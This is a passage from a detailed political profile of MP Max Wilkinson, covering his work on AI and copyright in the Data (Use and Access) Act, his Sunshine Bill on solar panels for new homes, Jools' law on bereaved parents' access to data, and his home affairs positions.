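Wilkinson voted for new clause 2 on 7 May and for keeping the Lords' disclosure amendment on 14 May, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) and its list for the second vote. Beyond the Vote's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025) and *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) give the totals for the later votes, except for the 10 June total, which comes from TheyWorkForYou.

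During that week in May, Conservative support grew from six votes for new clause 2 to about 90 for keeping amendment 49B. Wilkinson's challenge in February probably had little to do with the change. The Lords amendment required only disclosure, which was easier to support than a rule that applied in other countries, and voting for it did not commit anyone to opt-in.

At culture questions, before another of the votes later that day, Wilkinson told ministers that the creative industries relied on the culture department to fight for them over AI and copyright. That afternoon Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he regretted appearing to take sides by naming a preferred option and no longer believed that opt-out could bring the two sides together, as Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. He still opposed the Lords amendment, saying that it was not comprehensive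 enough and that Britain should not pretend to have legal reach over copying that had already happened abroad.

### How the dispute ended, and what has happened since

The Lords gave way on 11 June 2025 and the bill became law on 19 June, according to the Labour MP Vaz (2025). The Act contains neither an opt-in nor an opt-out and does not make developers disclose anything. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the government had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months. Ministers also had to give Parliament a progress statement after six months.

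Wilkinson's side lost on the text of the law but did better on opt-out. In March 2026 the UK government said that opt-out was no longer its preferred option, after most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation had rejected it. That count somewhat exaggerates the breadth of opinion, since many responses repeated or built on template letters. The government also admitted that it had little firm evidence on whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to Britain, which weakens the economic case it had made for opt-out.

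Wilkinson can claim a small part in this retreat, but it would very likely have happened without him. He had argued against opt-out from a frontbench post since January 2025. Kidron, famous musicians, trade bodies and several Labour MPs had also opposed it, and reports that ministers might partly back down appeared by 26 February, the day after the consultation closed.

He continued to raise the issue after the Act passed. In *Arts*, a written question of 1 July, Wilkinson (2025) asked whether the culture department had assessed the possible conflict between copyright exemptions for AI and its plans for the creative sector. He left the brief that September. The following March, his Liberal Democrat colleague Sarah Gibson tabled a motion, signed by 22 MPs, calling for stronger transparency duties on AI developers (UK Parliament, 2026).

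The government has not adopted the opt-in rule Wilkinson wanted. In its March 2026 report, it said it would not reform copyright until it was confident the changes would work. In the meantime it would gather evidence, develop best practice on transparency with the industry and not intervene in the licensing market. In August it told supporters of Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* that it was still considering their proposal for a legal duty to disclose training data.

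By October it was not even clear which minister was responsible. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the creative industries minister, the Conservative committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked who led on the subject after a reorganisation of departments. She also noted that the government had not yet said what regulation it intended.

The courts may settle part of the question first. In November 2026 the picture agency Getty Images asked the Court of Appeal to find that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* notes that Getty had failed to persuade the High Court of this a year earlier.

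### Manipulated video and other AI risks

Wilkinson has also spoken about AI and misinformation, after the Reform UK account posted the altered clip of him in May 2025. He told the PPA that somebody had used AI to manipulate remarks he made while sitting behind Nigel Farage. By his account, more than 100,000 people saw the clip before it came down, and he received a lot of abuse and some threatening posts. He reported it to X but got no reply, and found no option for reporting a post as AI-manipulated. He concluded only that political parties should not use misinformation in their campaigns.

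Since moving to home affairs, he has also spoken about police use of AI. None of these statements concerns AI systems escaping human control, and the phrase "domination by AI operators" in his January speech came from an answer Gemini gave about copyright.

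## Proposing laws from outside government: solar panels, bereaved parents and home affairs

Wilkinson also introduced two bills in October 2024. Neither became law, but the government later adopted much of one and part of the other. Ministers can do this by adding a clause to a government bill or by making regulations, which are detailed rules under an existing Act. So an MP outside government can change the law without winning a vote if a minister takes up the idea, though it is hard to tell whether the MP persuaded the minister or the minister would have done it anyway.

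Wilkinson's solar bill had priority for debate because he won one of 20 places in the ballot, a lottery for MPs held early in each session. Even so, only a handful of ballot bills become law, according to Parallel Parliament's *New Homes (Solar Generation) Bill 2024-26*. His bill for bereaved parents was a presentation bill, which any MP can introduce after the fifth Wednesday of the session, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media (Access to Accounts) Bill 2024-26*. MPs rarely get to debate presentation bills.

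### The Sunshine Bill

The New Homes (Solar Generation) Bill, which Wilkinson called the Sunshine Bill, would have required solar panels on new homes from 1 October 2026. The panels had to cover an area equal to at least 40% of the building's ground floor, or as much as would fit if the roof was too small. The bill allowed exemptions for very tall buildings, homes where panels would be uneconomic and sites better suited to another form of renewable energy.

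At second reading on 17 January 2025, Wilkinson put the cost at about £5,200 a home, little more than 1% of the average price of a new one. He said that fitting panels during construction was at least 10% cheaper than adding them later, and that owners would recover the money through lower bills. Parallel Parliament's *New Homes (Solar Generation) Bill* (2025) also records his argument that developers should support the bill for business reasons, because buyers wanted solar panels. There is still a case for a law despite this demand, because people choosing between the few new homes for sale in one town often have to take what the builder offers.

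One of his figures was misleading. Citing research by the MCS Foundation, a clean energy charity that had advised him on the bill, he said that panels on 1.5 million homes would equal two more nuclear power stations like Sizewell C. With a typical 3.5-kilowatt system on each home, they would generate roughly a fifth as much electricity over a year as one Sizewell C. Their peak output in bright sun would be close to that of two such stations, but British solar panels average only about a tenth of their peak over a year, while a nuclear station runs most of the time.

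Matthew Pennycook, the housing minister, agreed with the aim but would not support the bill. He said the government already planned to include solar in the Future Homes Standard, a new set of building regulations. Parallel Parliament's *New Homes (Solar Generation) Bill* (2025) records his objections. He thought 40% coverage was not feasible on many homes, such as those with dormer windows, and feared that councils would have to handle a large number of exemption requests. He also thought October 2026 was too soon for an industry that plans at least two years ahead, and that the bill did not give builders enough opportunity to finish existing sites under the old rules.

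His point about timing was fair, but his point about coverage was weaker because the bill already allowed for small roofs, though somebody would still have had to decide how much each roof could hold. The Green MP Ellie Chowns objected that these were technical matters and that second reading was about the principle. Pennycook replied that the issues were not minor and that a private member's bill might be the slower route.

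He asked Wilkinson not to force a vote and offered to work with him on the government's own rules. Wilkinson agreed. MPs adjourned the debate until 11 July 2025, according to the countryside charity CPRE's *Sunshine Bill debate calling for solar PV on new homes adjourned* (2025). The bill never became an Act. Wilkinson gave up little by agreeing, because Labour's large majority meant he would almost certainly have lost a vote.

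### What the government put into its own rules

On 6 June 2025 the government confirmed that the Future Homes Standard would include solar panels. Its press release, *Rooftop solar for new builds to save people money*, contrasted this with the Conservative government's 2023 proposal, under which a new home would have needed either 40% coverage or no panels. Labour intended to require a reasonable amount of solar even where 40% would not fit.

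The final rules for England followed in March 2026. The housing ministry (MHCLG) set them out in *The Future Homes and Buildings Standards* (2026), and they are close to Wilkinson's bill in most respects.

| | Wilkinson's bill | Government rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 October 2026 | 24 March 2027 for most homes |
| What builders must install | Solar panels, with an exemption for suitable alternatives | Renewable electricity generation, usually solar panels |
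| Normal amount | At least 40% of ground-floor area | A reasonable output; 40% of ground-floor area is enough |
| If 40% will not fit | As much as will fit | A smaller amount, or none if the roof cannot produce 720 kWh a year |
| Tall buildings | Exempt if very tall | Exempt if a storey is at least 18 metres up |

On the day of the June announcement, the Liberal Democrats said in *Lib Dems celebrate Sunshine Bill victory* (2025) that Wilkinson's campaign and his negotiations with ministers had secured the decision. The government's press release does not mention him.

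Much evidence suggests that the policy was coming anyway. The Conservatives had consulted on 40% coverage seven months before Wilkinson became an MP. In October 2024, eight days after he introduced his bill and before he published its text, the ministry said it wanted solar panels "on as many new homes as possible" (MHCLG's *Reporting on the Future Homes Standard and solar panels* (2024)). Energy companies and trade bodies had also lobbied for it, some for years.

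The best evidence for Wilkinson's influence is the treatment of small roofs. The 2023 proposal would have exempted builders entirely if they could not reach 40%. His bill would have made them fit what they could, and the government moved to something similar after its minister had offered him talks. But the ministry attributes its approach to the consultation responses and its own further investigations, and it tested the draft rules on developers and the solar industry. Wilkinson probably helped to keep ministers to a promise they had already partly made, but saying that he won the policy for them goes too far.

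The party also said in June 2025 that he would have changed the law within a year of his election. But the government did not lay the regulations before Parliament until March 2026, after promising them for autumn 2025. Wilkinson then said that "all new homes built from 2028" would have solar panels, according to the Liberal Democrats' *Solar panel announcement* (2026). Most will, but the rules exempt tall blocks of flats and unsuitable roofs. Builders can also finish homes under the old standard if they file the plans by 24 March 2027 and start work within the following year.

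### Jools' law

Ellen Roome, one of Wilkinson's constituents, lost her son Jools in April 2022, when he was 14. She wanted to see his social media data in case it helped to explain his death. In a debate on her petition on 13 January 2025, Wilkinson said the police had not fully investigated Jools's accounts because they had no reason to suspect a crime, and the inquest had not required a thorough analysis of them. He said the companies had refused her access, and a court order would have meant very high legal fees. Parallel Parliament's *Children's Social Media Accounts Debate* (2025) records his comparison with earlier generations of parents, who could look through a child's diaries and letters.

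His Social Media (Access to Accounts) Bill would have required social media companies to give parents access to the accounts of a child who had died. It did not cover living children, and Wilkinson accepted that automatic access to their accounts could create new dangers.

The bill had little chance of a debate, so he turned to the Data Bill. At its second reading on 12 February 2025, he asked ministers to give bereaved parents access to the data, to make companies keep it for a suitable period and to make it available to inquests. These demands are separate because a right of access is useless if the company has already deleted the account, and a company can keep data for a coroner without showing it to a parent.

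Chris Bryant, the data minister, focused mainly on inquests in his reply. He said coroners could use a new process in the bill, hoped this would be enough and offered to discuss going further. He also warned that letting families into children's accounts could put children at risk. Wilkinson pointed out that his own bill applied only after a child had died, and Bryant conceded the point, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) shows.

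Wilkinson was right about the child, but an account also holds messages from friends, who may be children too. The government had said in its reply to Roome's petition that companies must still consider other people's personal data (UK Parliament).

His next amendment dealt with the problem. It would have let parents request up to 12 months of data from before the death, LBC's *Mum who fears never knowing why her child died backs data disclosure* reported. Under new clause 11, as printed by Westminster Brief, parents would not need a court order. A company could withhold or redact material that unduly infringed someone else's privacy, and could refuse if the child had opted out before death. The proposal was more careful than his February speech suggested, although it would have left the company to judge whose privacy mattered more.

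MPs debated the clause at report stage on 7 May. Bryant again pointed to coroners, and one supporter of the clause replied that parents still needed a legal right to the data. Bryant asked MPs not to press their amendments, and new clause 11 did not become part of the Act.

Section 124 of the Act does contain the coroners' process, which Outer Temple's *Enhanced Information Gathering Powers for Coroners in Child Death Investigations* describes as a key development. When a coroner notifies Ofcom, the communications regulator, Ofcom must order online services to keep a dead child's data for a possible inquest. Wilkinson can take little credit for this, because the previous government's data bill had included a similar measure. Under section 124, a company could still delete the data before a coroner notified Ofcom.

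The government moved to close that gap in February 2026. Roome said that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, rang her on 13 February to promise that data would be preserved automatically. According to SoGlos' *'No platform gets a free pass'*, the resulting amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill requires companies to preserve a child's data unless the child's online activity is clearly not relevant to the death. The bill had become law by early May, according to *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

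Before that, on 11 March, a peer working with Roome said that the preservation period was too short, even though it could be extended, because 45% of inquests take longer than six months and 18% take more than a year. The peer also raised a conflict with American law, which may prevent companies in the United States from releasing the contents of messages. A minister had admitted in a letter that the interpretation of the American statute was "not settled", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Peers also debated whether police should have to treat online harm as a primary line of enquiry when a child dies (Parallel Parliament). That requirement would have addressed the first obstacle in Wilkinson's account of Roome's case.

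Ministers met Wilkinson's request on keeping data and most of his request on inquests. They did not adopt his third request, the parents' right of access that gave his bill its name. He had also wanted help for families whose children had already died, but a duty to preserve data cannot recover anything a company has deleted.

Wilkinson claimed less credit for this result than for solar panels. His Commons motion of 25 February 2026 thanked Roome and welcomed the government's decision to adopt "the principles" of her campaign (UK Parliament). This was fair, since Roome had campaigned for years with help from other bereaved families, peers and MPs of several parties, including Labour's Lola McEvoy. Wilkinson contributed a bill and a detailed amendment, and spoke for her in the chamber.

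### Home affairs and the small boats claim

On 30 September 2025, Ed Davey moved Wilkinson to home affairs, which covers policing, immigration and public order. Wilkinson now faced Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary. In December 2025 he welcomed the national inquiry into grooming gangs and asked how it would stay independent and avoid stigmatising whole communities. In January 2026 he said that a worrying number of working-age Britons were leaving the country. Mahmood replied that the method of counting them had changed and that the numbers were fairly flat.

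On 18 August 2026 he made his largest policy announcement, calling for Britain to join the EU's Migration and Asylum Pact. In the Liberal Democrats' *Restoring safety, order and fairness to our asylum system*, he said membership would let Britain return people who arrive by small boat to the first EU country they had entered, and check their fingerprints and other biometric data against EU records. In exchange, Britain would do its "bit" to look after refugees across Europe. He wanted refugees to come by safe routes under international agreements.

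The article gives no figures for how many people Britain would accept or how much it would pay, and the EU would have to agree to let a non-member join. Returns may also be harder than Wilkinson implied. Britain belonged to an earlier EU returns system until the end of 2020, and in its last years as a member it sent back at most a few hundred people a year. Access to the biometric records looks like the more dependable benefit, because officials could see who had already been refused asylum elsewhere.

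Wilkinson supported the policy with the false claim that "not a single small boat crossed the Channel" before the Brexit referendum of June 2016. The August article says much the same. The fact-checking charity Full Fact rated the claim false on 25 September in *Small boat crossings didn't start after the Brexit referendum* (2026), citing documented cases of people crossing secretly by small boat before the vote. It also noted that arrivals have increased significantly over the last decade.

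He could accurately have said that crossings were rare before the referendum and common afterwards, but that would not show that Brexit caused the increase. Numbers began to climb in 2018, while Britain still belonged to the EU and its returns system. Leaving that system therefore cannot have started the problem, though it may have made it worse.

### Protest and facial recognition

Wilkinson has taken a traditional Liberal position on protest. In December 2025 the government proposed to add the life sciences sector to the "key national infrastructure" protected by the Public Order Act 2023, which makes it a crime to interfere with such sites. Wilkinson told the committee considering the regulations that the industry needed protection, but that police already had strong powers against dangerous or obstructive behaviour. He thought the change could criminalise peaceful campaigners with ethical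 concerns, and accused Labour of following the Conservatives down an "authoritarian path".

He somewhat overstated the danger, since the offence concerns interference with how a site works and would not normally apply to a march outside the gates. But it could apply to a peaceful blockade, and he had reason to ask why the existing powers were not enough. Parliament can only accept or reject regulations of this kind, so he could not propose a narrower version.

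He has been more cautious about police technology. Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with those of people the police want to find. A false match can lead officers to stop an innocent person, and the system is biased if it makes false matches more often for some ethnic groups than for others.

On 26 January 2026, when Mahmood announced her plans for police reform, Wilkinson asked her to ensure "proper safeguards" so that the technology was not biased and people from ethnic minorities would not be "wrongfully criminalised". He did not oppose its use, call for a pause or say which safeguards he wanted. He raised the issue at the end of a long list of questions, after police numbers, station counters, rural crime and the future of Gloucestershire's small force.

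According to Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform White Paper* (2026), Mahmood called live facial recognition "incredibly important" and said the government was consulting on rules to stop it having a distorted effect. She added that a new National Police Service would help forces adopt technology quickly and to the standards people expected. Wilkinson had not asked how accurate a system would have to be before police could use it, and Mahmood did not say.
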